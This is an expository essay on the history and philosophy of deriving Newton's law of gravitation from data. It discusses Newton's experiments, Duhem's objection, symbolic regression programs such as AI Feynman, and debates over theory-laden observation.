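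Newton inherited no settled concept of mass, as earlier writers had used weight or bulk. The philosophers Zvi Biener and Chris Smeenk argue that the *Principia* itself contains two conflicting ideas of "quantity of matter". One comes from Newton's picture of extended bodies, and the other is the mass that his laws of motion require. Cotes also noticed this conflict.

### Did Newton do no experiments?

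Derman is right that Newton never measured the pull between two objects, but wrong that he "did no experiments". Besides testing pendulums of gold and wood, Newton timed a weight swinging in a circle to check Huygens's figure for gravity and ran collision experiments to support the third law.

Newton also did something close to the regression that Derman says he didn't do, but on the resistance of air and water, not gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he wanted to know how resistance depends on speed. He let pendulums swing until they slowed down and tried to fit the losses with a sum of two or three terms, each a power of the speed, but no such sum fitted all his data. Later he dropped spheres through water and from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral. The results were close to a force proportional to the density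 of the fluid, the square of the sphere's diameter and the square of its speed. But resistance isn't a sum of separate contributions of the kind he tried to fit, and the approach failed. The encyclopedia calls the result "merely a curve-fit". Newton got a useful approximation rather than a law, even though he set the conditions himself and chose sensible variables.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational force between objects in a laboratory in 1798, 111 years after the *Principia*. He hung a light rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and brought up two lead spheres of about 160 kg each. The spheres pulled on each ball with about one fifty-millionth of its weight, which twisted the wire. Cavendish wanted to know the density of the Earth, so he compared the pull of a lead sphere with the pull of the Earth. He used Newton's law to allow for their different sizes and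 distances, so the experiment did not test how the force depends on distance. He found that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water. Newton had guessed five or six times.

### Duhem's objection

Newton claimed to have deduced the law from the phenomena. The French physicist Pierre Duhem denied this in a 1906 book, part of which appears in English as *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954). If every body attracts every other, the planets pull on one another and on the Sun, so none of them moves in a perfect ellipse or sweeps out exactly equal areas in equal times. Universal gravitation therefore "formally contradicts" Kepler's laws, and nobody can deduce a conclusion from premises it contradicts.

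The contradiction is real but small. Jupiter pulls the Sun, so Jupiter's true distance is about 0.03% greater than the period law predicts. In Newton's table, the distances for Jupiter from Kepler and the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau differ by about 0.55%, so nobody then could have detected the effect.

Duhem also pointed out that Kepler's laws describe only positions and times, so Newton needed laws of motion, which people had tested only crudely, to turn them into statements about force and mass. He added that because Kepler's laws are only approximate, infinitely many force laws would fit them equally well. For Duhem, the real evidence came later, when astronomers calculated how the planets disturb one another and their observations matched the calculations. The most striking case was Neptune, which they discovered by working out what was disturbing Uranus.

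The philosopher William Harper replies that Newton's theorems turn the phenomena into measurements of the force, because each possible value of a phenomenon corresponds to a particular force law. If the planets' periods were proportional to r^1.49, the exponent of the force would be −1.98, and if the farthest point of an orbit advanced by 1.8° per revolution, the exponent would be −2.01. On this view, Kepler's laws are best-fitting curves through a growing body of data, and correcting them slightly for the planets' pulls on each other doesn't undo the inference to the force.

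Smith answers that Newton's premises were approximate from the start. Newton proved that the theorems he used still hold when "exactly" becomes "very nearly" in both premise and conclusion. He therefore deduced that an inverse-square law held very nearly for the planets from the 1580s to the 1680s, which is consistent with his premises. He made a separate decision, under his rules of reasoning, to treat the law as exact and universal, and he regarded that decision as open to revision.

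According to Smith, the decision was useful because an exact law implies that Kepler's laws would hold exactly if nothing but the Sun pulled on the planets. Any systematic departure from Kepler's laws must then have a physical cause that astronomers can look for. But when a fitted curve misses the data, the cause may be the choice of curve, as it was with Newton's resistance formula.

Harper and Smith answer Duhem's charge of contradiction, but not all his other points. Smith agrees that the planetary data alone support only an approximate law, and Newton still had to start with the concepts of force and mass.

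### Which steps were fits?

Kepler fitted his circular model to data, and a program could now find his period law almost instantly. A power-law fit to only Mercury and Saturn from the table above gives T proportional to r^1.503, which corresponds to an acceleration proportional to r^−2.005. But the program would have to be set up to calculate an acceleration towards the Sun. Someone who thought, like Kepler, that the Sun pushes the planets along their orbits would have had no reason to calculate one. Newton built on the argument, already made by Descartes and Huygens, that a body moves in a straight line unless something deflects it.

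Proposition 45 lets astronomers calculate the exponent in the force law from the rate at which an orbit rotates. Fitting the observations can give that rate, but its relation to the exponent comes from a theorem about motion.

In the Moon test, Newton had to suspect that the Moon's acceleration and a falling stone's were related before he could fit a law to them. The stone accelerates at 9.81 m/s² at 1 Earth radius, and the Moon at 0.00272 m/s² at 60 Earth radii. If we assume a power law, the exponent is −2.00. The calculation is easy, but the Moon's figure came from astronomy and the stone's from pendulum clocks, and since Aristotle people had generally assumed that the heavens and the Earth obeyed different laws.

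To include the masses in the law, Newton needed both a new concept and new experiments. Records of orbits give the acceleration of each planet but not the force on it. His pendulum experiments established that the force on an attracted body is proportional to its mass, and this part of the step resembles fitting. He added the mass of the attracting body by applying his third law across empty space, though he had no direct evidence that it held there.

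## Does a table of masses, distances and forces already contain the law?

Applied to gravitation, Hosu's scheme needs a table of forces, and nobody could have drawn one up before Cavendish. Suppose that someone now hangs lead balls near one another, varies their masses and the distance between their centres, and measures the pull in nanonewtons (billionths of a newton). Four rows might look like this:

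| Row | m₁ (kg) | m₂ (kg) | r (m) | F (nN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 166.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.2 | 333.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 150 | 0.2 | 250.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 0.4 | 41.7 |

Assume that the force is a constant multiplied by some power of each of the other quantities:

F = C m₁ᵃ m₂ᵇ rᶜ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln F = ln C + a ln m₁ + b ln m₂ + c ln r

The four unknowns enter linearly, so four rows are enough to find them. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in m₁, and doubling it doubles the force, so a = 1. Between rows 1 and 3, m₂ and the force both grow by half, so b = 1. Between rows 1 and 4, the distance doubles and the force falls to a quarter, so c = −2. C is then about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is G in standard units.

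A spreadsheet could instantly recover the law from a table of masses, distances and forces. A sceptic would say that since this calculation is so easy, the hard part of Newton's achievement must have been making the table.

### What the maker of the table had to know

Whoever chose the table's columns had already decided that mass matters and that colour, temperature and material don't. They also needed a way to measure mass. Scales compare weights, and weight is proportional to mass only because gravity accelerates all materials equally, which Newton had to establish by experimenting with pendulums.

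To record a single force for each pair of balls, the experimenter has to assume that they can treat two bodies in isolation. In row 1, the Earth pulls on the 1 kg ball nearly 60 million times as hard as the other ball does, and the walls and the experimenter pull on it too. The experimenter has to assume that separate pulls add up, so that a support can cancel the Earth's pull without changing the others.

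Forces are also inferred. In an experiment like Cavendish's, the experimenter measures the angle through which a wire twists. To convert this angle into a force, they assume that the twist is proportional to the force, and find the wire's stiffness by timing the swings of the hanging rod. Calculating the stiffness from this timing requires F = ma. Derman complained that a formula for the force leaves out the law of motion, but the experimenter had already used that law to fill in the F column.

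Finally, the experimenter had to keep other influences out of the measurements. Opposite electric charges of less than a billionth of a coulomb on each ball would double the force in row 1, and a person can pick up hundreds of times as much charge by walking across a carpet. Like gravity, the electric force falls off as the inverse square of distance, so if the charges were the same in every row, the fit would still give the correct exponent of −2 for distance, but the constant and the exponents of the masses would be wrong. Draughts can also disturb the measurements, and an experimenter who had never thought about charge or moving air would have had no reason to guard against either.

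### Searching for a formula

Taking logarithms worked because the law is a product of powers, a form that whoever took them had already guessed. Symbolic regression assumes less about the law's form. A program typically represents a formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as + and × where the branches join. Many programs keep a population of trees, compare each with the data, discard the worst, and make new ones by altering a branch or swapping branches between trees. PySR, a widely used program, works this way.

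A longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one, so the program has to trade accuracy against length. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, describe a program of that name that can list formulas from the shortest upwards and score each one in bits:

log₂ N + λ log₂ (ε / 10⁻¹⁵)

Here N is the formula's place in the list, ε is its typical error, and λ is the square root of the number of rows. The formula with the lowest score wins. With 100 rows, λ is 10, so halving the error saves 10 bits. A formula with half the error therefore wins only if its N is less than 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as large. Under this rule, 1/r² would beat the version with a cubic polynomial added, which fitted the same three measurements perfectly but takes many more symbols.

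Listing formulas doesn't get far on its own. For gravitation, Udrescu and Tegmark gave the program the positions of the two bodies instead of the distance between them, so the formula it had to find was

F = Gm₁m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

Writing Newton's law with only the nine variables and the four operations of arithmetic takes 29 symbols. There are about 1.5 × 10²⁹ valid formulas of that length, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 300 times the age of the universe.

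AI Feynman gets round this by breaking the problem into smaller ones. It starts with dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Gm₁²/x₁² has units of force, so dividing the gravitational force by it leaves a pure number, which can depend only on other pure numbers, such as m₂/m₁ and y₂/x₁. Six of these ratios replace the original nine inputs.

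The program then trains a neural network on the simplified table to estimate the output for inputs that aren't in any row. The next tests require these estimates, but the network itself isn't the answer. To test for symmetry, the program adds the same amount to two inputs and checks whether the network's output stays the same. If it does, only the difference between the inputs matters, and one variable can replace both. For gravitation, the program found two such pairs, the y coordinates and the z coordinates.

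The remaining function had four inputs, and the program tested whether it was separable, meaning that it splits into factors with no inputs in common. If f(u, v) is a function of u times a function of v, then

f(u, v) = f(u, v₀) f(u₀, v) / f(u₀, v₀)

for any fixed u₀ and v₀, and the network can check this. The mass ratio separated from the positions in this way. The factor for the masses turned out to be m₂/m₁ itself. The factor for the positions was not a polynomial, but one divided by it was, and an ordinary polynomial fit found the sum of three squares. The whole process took 5,975 seconds and a million rows.

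### Where the inverse square came from

The program therefore found that the coordinates matter only through the distance between the bodies. It's less clear that it found the inverse square, because the units of G already imply it. Force has units of kg·m/s² and G has units of m³/(kg·s²). No other column involves seconds, so the formula must contain G to the first power. G contributes three factors of metres, but a force has only one, so the positions must contribute metres to the power −2. Doubling every distance must therefore cut the force to a quarter, whatever the data are. The units of G come from Newton's law, so anyone who knows them can already work out the exponent.

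Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, similarly objects that the researchers had to give G its correct dimensions, whereas Newton didn't know them and had to introduce the constant himself. This is a fair criticism of the main result. But Udrescu and Tegmark also ran the program without dimensional analysis, and it still solved 93 of their 100 equations. One of these was gravitation, for which it used the network six times and got the exponent from the data.

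G still had its own column, with a different value in each row, although no experiment can vary it. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the tables' faults. The speed of light also varied, usually between 1 and 5.

The economist Gary Smith raised two other objections in Mind Matters' *AI* (2020). First, the researchers told the program which variables were in the equation, whereas Newton had to decide what gravitational force depends on. Second, the program's output didn't show whether a formula was correct. The program needed a million rows of data to find the law of gravitation, so its best formulas with fewer rows must have been wrong, and the researchers could tell only because they already had the answer.

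Gary Smith is right about the variables but only partly right on the second point. The program stops on its own once a formula's error is below a threshold, and nobody has to approve the result. But a wrong formula's error can also be below the threshold. Udrescu and Tegmark note that, for some complicated equations, the program will return a formula that is too simple if it has too few rows of data.

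Nemenman also doubts that the method would work on real measurements. For the gravitation formula, the largest random error the program could tolerate was about one part in 100,000 of the typical force. Physicists today know G only to about two parts in 100,000. He suspects that gravitation needs so many rows because the force becomes infinite at zero distance, and networks may handle such functions poorly. He adds that an ordinary linear regression on pairs of nearly matching rows could detect the symmetries without a network. He thinks it is harder to know which symmetries to look for in fields such as biology, where the familiar ones from physics may not apply.

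### Columns that don't belong

The sceptic's argument is weaker if the table can contain columns that don't matter. If the table of lead balls also includes the temperature of the room, with a few more rows in which it varies, the fit has an extra exponent, which comes out at zero when the data are accurate. So the maker of the table doesn't need to know which quantities the force depends on, as long as the right ones are among the columns. But the fit can't add a column that nobody recorded, such as charge.

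Nobody put the exponents in by hand either. If the force in row 4 had been 18.5 nN, the same fit would have returned about −3.2. Real measurements won't give exactly −2. If the force in row 4 came out 2% too high, the fit would return −1.97, and concluding that the true exponent is −2 would take someone's judgement or a rule that favours short formulas.

Fitting the table can rule out a column only if the rows vary in the right way. All the balls in the table are lead, so their volumes are proportional to their masses, and a formula with volumes in place of masses would fit every row. More rows of lead balls wouldn't help. Showing that the force depends on mass rather than volume requires a ball of another material, so that the material varies as it did when Newton put gold in one of his pendulums and wood in the other.

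Programs have become much better at finding equations from such tables, but they have also had a lot of help. AI Feynman solved all 100 of the original equations, which come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Eureqa, an older commercial program, solved 71, but not gravitation. The researchers had used these equations to improve AI Feynman, so they ran a fairer test with 20 harder equations that they kept back until they had finished the program. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa solved 3.

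AI Feynman's success rate was only 55.8% on the Feynman equations in SRBench, a benchmark that tests many programs under common rules. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, November 2026) reached 74.1% by looking for a differential equation that the data satisfy and then solving it. That method needs very accurate data. Its success rate fell below 1% at every level of added noise, while AI Feynman's was still 33.1% at the lowest level. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of AI Feynman that is typically far more robust to noise than the first.

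*InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) reports a score of 95% on the 100 equations. Its system uses a language model to suggest units, outlines of formulas and useful combinations of variables, and then runs PySR. The score is high, but the language model's training text almost certainly included the Feynman equations, so the score is weak evidence that the system could find laws nobody has written down.

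All these tables contained only the columns that the formula needs, a problem that Matsubara and colleagues illustrate with friction. The force of friction is the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the surfaces together, but someone who didn't know that would probably also record the area of contact and the speed. Matsubara's group rebuilt the tables with realistic ranges of values and proper constants, and made a second set with up to three irrelevant columns per table. *MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared many programs on both sets, including its own, which uses a neural network trained on artificial equations to propose rough formulas and then repairs them by searching. The table gives the percentage of equations that each of three programs recovered exactly.

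| Program | Easy equations | Easy, with irrelevant columns | Hard equations | Hard, with irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 30.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| PySR | 60.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| MOSAIC-SR | 84.7 | 74.0 | 34.8 | 31.2 |

In 2022, the leading programs depended heavily on someone choosing the right columns for them. The newest program hardly does, at least when the data have no noise and there are thousands of rows, but someone must still record suitable quantities in a suitable form. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which deals with the Moon's motion, reports that symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates.

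### Balls from a bridge

The lead-ball table was clean because someone had excluded the air. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when air is present, using videos of balls falling about 35 metres from a bridge in Vancouver. The balls included a golf ball, basketballs and whiffle balls, which are light plastic balls with holes. Each ball was dropped twice and filmed on a hand-held iPad.

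They estimated each ball's height x, velocity v and acceleration from the videos, then applied a method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy starts with a list of candidate terms, in this case all the products of x and v up to the third degree. It fits the acceleration as a weighted sum of them, deletes the terms with small weights, and repeats these two steps.

Fitted one ball at a time, most of the equations included a term for height, as if gravity changed noticeably between the bridge and the ground. Two had a constant acceleration and no air resistance at all. The researchers then required all the balls to have the same terms, though the weights could differ. This removed the height terms and left equations of the form

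acceleration = α + βv

which is gravity plus a simple kind of air resistance. So the method found the right sort of law only after someone had assumed that the balls obey a common one. That is a real hypothesis, but a fairly modest one, since it doesn't specify what the common terms are.

Even then, the weights were not good. One drop of a whiffle ball gave an acceleration of −9.81 − 0.56v metres per second squared, which is plausible, but one drop of a basketball gave −6.71 + 0.15v. Because v is negative for a falling ball, the basketball equation implies that the air pushes the ball downwards. The values of α, the constant term, ranged from −6.71 to −9.81, so nobody would have concluded from them that gravity accelerates every ball equally.

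Better cameras would help, but de Silva and colleagues point out that one can't design an experiment to remove air resistance without already suspecting that air matters. Galileo reduced its effect by rolling balls down ramps. The fit also assumed from the start that acceleration is what needs explaining, an idea that comes from Newton's mechanics.

### The name of the gas

In Hosu's own example, *If Van der Waals was a neural network*, the network predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature, amount and name. To collect such data, people first had to invent thermometers and pressure gauges, learn to count moles, and separate pure gases from mixtures. Van der Waals also chose which conditions to study, concentrating on those where the ideal gas equation failed. But nobody gave the network the terms an²/V² and nb, or anything equivalent. It would have to infer them from the data,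 just as a network trained on the gravitation table would have to infer the exponents.

The name column is unusual because a gas's name shows only which rows belong together, whereas van der Waals's equation describes each gas with two constants, a and b. Using names assumes less than the equation does, but a network can't predict anything about a gas whose name wasn't in its training data. With the equation, two readings on a new gas are enough to predict its pressure at other volumes and temperatures, at least approximately. For example, the equation gives the pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide in a litre flask as about 22.4 bar at 300 kelvin and 31.1 bar at 400 kelvin. The difference between these two pressures gives b, and either pressure then gives a.

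One way to fix this is to limit the network to two numbers for each gas. A network usually turns a name into a short list of numbers, which it learns during training. If the list had only two numbers, one could freeze the rest of the network and find the pair for a new gas from a few readings, much as one finds a and b. The network would then have something like van der Waals's equation, although it might need many gases to get there, and its two numbers might not have meanings as clear as the attraction between molecules and the space they take up.

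The same trick would make the gravitation table less dependent on Newton. Replace the masses with names, such as "ball A" and "ball B", and fit one number for each ball:

ln F = u_A + u_B + c ln r

With enough balls in enough pairings, c comes out at −2, and each ball's u is the logarithm of its mass plus a constant shared by all the balls. Nobody would need to weigh a ball or know that mass mattered. That would answer the sceptic's objection to the mass columns but not the one to the F column, because somebody still has to know what a force is and how to measure one from the twist of a wire.

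## Must every observation presuppose a hypothesis?

The sceptic's objection to the F column is one case of the general claim that nobody can observe anything without already having a hypothesis. If the claim is right, the objection would apply to Tycho's lists of planetary positions as well as to measurements with lead balls, and any program that learned from records would be finishing work a person had begun.

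The claim that every observation presupposes a hypothesis can mean different things. It may mean that data presuppose a question, since someone decided to look at the planets rather than the clouds. It may mean that data presuppose a vocabulary, which includes the concepts in the column headings and the instruments that produce the numbers. Or it may mean that data presuppose the answer, so that whoever made the records already had the law in mind, at least in outline. Only this last version would rule out discovering a law from data collected by people. The vocabulary version leaves room for discovery, but how much depends on how many of the law's concepts the vocabulary contains.

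### Collecting the facts first

The opposite view has a long history. *Hanson on observation* (Feser, 2025) describes the scientific method traditionally associated with the English philosopher Francis Bacon (died 1626), which starts by collecting observations free of theoretical preconceptions. On this view, only such neutral evidence can decide fairly between theories. Scientists then use induction to reason from particular cases to a general law, for example from many white swans to "all swans are white".

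The best-known modern version of this hope is *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), by Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired. He answered the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful by saying that companies like Google no longer had to settle for models at all. Scientists used to propose a model and then test it. Anderson thought that with enough data, algorithms could look for patterns without anyone proposing a model, and the numbers would "speak for themselves". He goes well beyond Hosu, who still relies on theory to choose what to measure.

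The physicist Sean Carroll's reply, *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), shows one difficulty. By its figures, the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, was about to produce 10 petabytes of data per second and store about 15 petabytes per year, or about a second and a half of output. A system called the trigger very quickly selects which collisions to keep, using criteria that people set. One of the largest datasets in science therefore depends on questions people asked beforehand. But someone can decide that a certain kind of collision is worth keeping without knowing what it will show.

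### What goes into a reading

Pierre Duhem's 1906 book, which denied that Newton had deduced his law from the phenomena, also gives a famous example of how observation depends on theory. A visitor to a laboratory sees a man pushing a metal rod into a series of holes while an iron bar with a mirror on it swings back and forth, throwing a spot of light onto a ruler. If the visitor asks what he is doing, the man will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying how the bar swings. Getting from the spot of light to the resistance requires a good deal of electrical theory, just as getting from a twisted wire to a force requires F = ma.

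Philosophers call observations like these theory-laden, and the term also applies to readings from simpler instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses the example of a thermometer. Anyone who takes its reading as a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers behave, even if they have never thought about them, and the reading is useless if those claims are false. The entry also questions whether this is a problem. If the claims are true, they are what connects the recorded number to the patient.

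The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the point from instruments to eyesight. In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) imagines Kepler and Tycho on a hill at dawn and asks whether they see the same thing. Light from the Sun affects their eyes in the same way, and if they drew what they saw, both would draw a bright disc between a green patch and a blue one. The usual explanation is that they have the same experience but interpret it differently, because Tycho thinks the Earth stands still and Kepler thinks it moves.

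Hanson rejects this explanation using a line drawing of a cube that can look like a box seen from below or from above. When the drawing flips, people see one box and then the other, without first taking in the lines and choosing an interpretation. He concludes that "theories and interpretations are 'there' in the seeing from the outset".

He may well be right about the experience of seeing. But he also grants that Tycho and Kepler see the same thing in one sense, and this is the sense that matters for records. If both men measured the Sun's height above the horizon at the same moment with the same instrument, they would write down the same angle. They would need shared terms for angles, horizons and times, but they wouldn't have to agree about whether the Earth moves.

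### Problems before observations

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, once began a lecture in Vienna by telling the physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper thought that inquiry starts with a problem, and that scientists guess at solutions and then try to refute them, without using induction.

*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) illustrates this with Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun gradually moves around the Sun in a way that Newton's laws couldn't fully explain. Einstein's theory of relativity was a new conjecture, and in 1919 Eddington's expedition tested it against Newton's theory by measuring the positions of stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Nobody had to observe Mercury's anomaly thousands of times, because a single observation can be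 enough if it conflicts with what people expect.

Mercury's motion was a problem only for people who had Newton's theory, so this example supports the claim that data presuppose a question. But the observations conflicted with that theory, so the example also counts against the claim that data presuppose the answer.

Popper also thought that machines could learn from experience. Masrani's *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* quotes a passage in which Popper describes an "inductive machine". One ball per second rolls out of a pipe. Some balls are steel and some are not, and they come in several colours. Whoever sets up this world can give it laws, for example that steel balls always arrive in threes, or that 40 of every 100 steel balls are yellow. The machine has a magnetic needle to detect steel, a colour detector, and counters. Its builders also adjust it to look for a certain kind of law, such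 as a rule about sequences or frequencies, without telling it the actual laws. Popper thought it could then find them. But it would succeed only because its builders had made a world that suited its method, and it couldn't find out by induction whether its world was suitable.

The table of lead balls is similar. Its columns correspond to the detectors, the assumption that the force is a product of powers corresponds to the kind of law, and the exponents, which the fit has to find, correspond to the actual laws. Popper's machine therefore gets a lot of help, including the form of the answer, but it still has something to discover.

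Vaden Masrani, a follower of Popper who works in machine learning, was answering the paper by Bruce Nielson and Daniel Elton, which asks how machine learning can work if Popper refuted induction. Nielson and Elton distinguish two things that people call induction. One is Bacon's supposed route from observations to justified universal laws, which they say doesn't exist. The other is statistical induction, which exists but gives only useful rules of thumb for the domain sampled. For example, a sound random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have been 100% white, because the black ones were in Australia. Nielson and Elton conclude that a statistical model predicts well only if its makers start with a correct theory about which variables matter, in this case location.

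Masrani replied that there was never a puzzle. In the eighteenth century David Hume showed that observations don't logically entail a general law, but people can still guess one. Machine learning works, on Masrani's account, because people choose datasets that have patterns in them. Nielson answered that he too had meant there was no real conflict, and that he was mainly interested in another theory, on which all knowledge comes from trying variations and keeping the better ones. Elton accepted the criticisms and said that he and Nielson had rushed the paper.

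Nielson and Elton set that theory out as a recipe whose first step is to start with a problem. One of Masrani's objections, which bears directly on discovery, is that this is good advice for people, who can recognise a new problem, but nobody can write it as a line of code. Every training run begins after somebody has chosen the task and the measure of success.

The swan example seems weaker than Nielson and Elton suggest. The samplers need to record where each swan lives, but they can do that without a theory that location affects colour, just as someone can record the room temperature in the lead-ball experiment out of caution. They also need to sample swans in Australia, because recording location doesn't help if it never varies. The conditions they sample therefore matter at least as much as their theory.

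### Wires and compass needles

Scientists have sometimes varied experimental conditions widely without a theory of what would happen. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle calls this exploratory experimentation. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he says that it typically occurs when scientists have no theory available, and sometimes not even suitable concepts. He argues that philosophers have neglected it because of the standard view that theories drive experiments.

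His main examples come from the early study of electromagnetism. In 1800 Alessandro Volta invented the battery, the first source of continuous electric current. For the next twenty years researchers looked for an effect of electricity on magnets and found none. Steinle recounts in *„Electrischer Conflict“ mit Potential* that some gave up and even declared such an effect impossible. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire carrying a current turns a compass needle.

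Ørsted did have a reason to look, because he believed that a single original power lay behind all natural phenomena and so expected electricity and magnetism to be connected. But this belief didn't tell him what the connection would look like. According to a later account by his former assistant Christopher Hansteen, he first laid the wire at right angles across the needle, and nothing noticeable happened. The needle swung when he tried the wire parallel to it.

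Once he had found an effect, he varied almost everything he could. He put glass, wood, metal, water and stone between the wire and the needle, and the needle still turned. He tried wires of platinum, gold, silver, brass and iron, and found that the metal changed only the size of the effect. Needles made of brass or glass didn't respond. The needle turned in opposite directions above and below the wire.

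In Paris, André-Marie Ampère arranged a needle so that the Earth's magnetism couldn't turn it, and found that it settled at right angles to the wire. It was hard to say which way the needle pointed, because nobody had a term for the left or right side of a current. Ampère imagined a man swimming along the wire with the current and facing the needle, whose north pole then turns towards his left hand. On Steinle's account, exploratory experimenters like Ampère vary many conditions, separate those the effect requires from those that only modify it, look for stable rules, and find a way to express them. The experimenters didn't need all the right concepts at the start, because they formed some of them along the way.

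According to the publisher's description of Steinle's book on the subject, Ampère and Michael Faraday, who was in England, responded to Ørsted's discovery with incompatible theories. Ampère's theory had forces acting directly across a distance, while Faraday's led to the idea of fields that fill the space between bodies. If the observations had presupposed an answer, they could hardly have led to both theories.

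Scientists have also done exploratory experiments more recently than the 1820s. In *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Elliott (2007) distinguishes several kinds in research on whether very small particles are poisonous, partly by how researchers vary the conditions.

Steinle's examples don't help much with the lead balls, though. Anyone near a compass can see it swing, but the pull between two lead balls is so weak that nobody would have noticed it by moving pieces of lead around to see what happened. Cavendish had to know there was something to look for and roughly how weak it would be. A table of gravitational forces therefore depends on earlier theory much more than Ørsted's list of materials does.

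### The theory-free ideal in machine learning

Philosophers who study machine learning still debate Anderson's essay. Mel Andrews uses "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should minimize or even eliminate theory, and that learning algorithms make this possible. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that theory enters when people formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this argument, since a learner with no prior assumptions can't predict unseen cases.

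Andrews compares two scientific uses of machine learning. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers built in a lot of biological knowledge, such as the fact that two amino acids are probably close together in the folded shape if a change to one tends to accompany a change to the other across related proteins. They also wrote an error measure specifically for protein geometry, which the system learns to reduce. Two of AlphaFold's creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

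The other case concerns gene activity in single cells. A popular procedure compresses measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional plot, in which researchers look for clusters of cells. Its supporters recommend it for relying on the data instead of human judgement. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The plot made the shape unrecognisable and showed groupings that weren't in the original.

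These cases are good evidence that knowledge of a subject helps, and that people who think they have no assumptions are likely to miss their bad ones. They aren't evidence that data contain the answer. AlphaFold's designers knew a great deal about proteins in general, but not how each protein folds. Andrews also uses "theory" to include any prior concept of the thing under study, so recognising that tonight's red dot is the same planet as last night's counts as theory. No learning is free of theory in that sense, but Hosu could accept this without giving up anything important.

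*Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) takes a position between the two sides. It calls the early hype about science without theory "seriously flawed", but it distinguishes building a model from using one. People can build a model with little reference to the theory of the field. The same network, for example, could fit the pressures of gases or the forces between lead balls. Theory is much harder to avoid when they use the model and interpret its output.

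In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato (2024) is concerned with the learner's assumptions more than the observer's. He uses the universal approximation theorem to argue against what he calls the illusion of predictions without assumptions. Whatever prediction we add to the data as if it had been observed, the theorem guarantees that some network fits both the real data and the invented point. The data alone therefore can't favour one prediction over another, and the choice has to depend on the learner's inductive bias.

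Scorzato accepts that all measurements are theory-laden, but notes that this affects a network and a traditional scientific model equally when they describe the same phenomena. This seems right, and it weakens the sceptic's complaint. If the F column incorporates some of Newton's mechanics, a physicist who fits a formula to it gets the same help as a network. If the network has a disadvantage, it lies in its inductive bias.

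Conventional machine learning methods represent every example as a fixed list of attributes that somebody believed to be relevant, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, and the philosopher Heather Champion want machines to take over more of this work, including the choice of questions. Their *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026) describes programs that are rewarded for taking actions whose results they predict badly. Programs of this kind learned to play many video games without using the score. They had something like a question, "what happens if I do this?", but no hypothesis about the answer. Krenn and Champion also warn that hidden biases in the design of artificial scientists could leave some possibilities unexplored. Letting a machine choose the questions doesn't remove the assumptions about what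 is worth asking.

### What Tycho's records took for granted

Tycho's observations of Mars presuppose the question of where the planet is at a given time. They also presuppose a vocabulary, because Tycho had to treat the dot he saw on different nights as one lasting object, measure its direction against the stars, and keep time. He also corrected some of his angles for the bending of light in the air, so those angles depend on a small theory of the atmosphere.

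Tycho Brahe had a hypothesis about the planets too, in which the Earth stood still. If data presupposed their answer, his records should have led to that one, but Kepler used them to argue for a moving Earth and elliptical orbits. The records also ruled out Kepler's own earlier idea of a circular orbit. Newton then used Kepler's results to argue for a force that neither Tycho nor Kepler had imagined.

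Kepler brought his own assumptions, including the Earth's motion, which he needed to turn directions into distances. But he added them years after Tycho had written the numbers down. They belong to Kepler's analysis, and someone with other assumptions could have analysed the same numbers differently.

Observations can sometimes assume what they are supposed to test. *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis* separates this thesis from milder ones about theory and observation, and says that if it held, science would amount to telling oneself stories. One can check for this by asking whether the records could have contradicted the idea being tested. Tycho's records could have contradicted his own system, Kepler's circular orbit or an inverse-square force, and they did contradict the circular orbit.

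The table of lead balls could have contradicted the inverse-square law, but not F = ma, because the experimenter had already used F = ma to calculate the forces. A single dataset can therefore depend on one part of a theory and still test another. Tycho's records depend on almost none of Newton's theory, but they also contain few of its quantities, since they list directions and times and no forces, masses or distances.

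## Which parts of the law can orbits alone determine?

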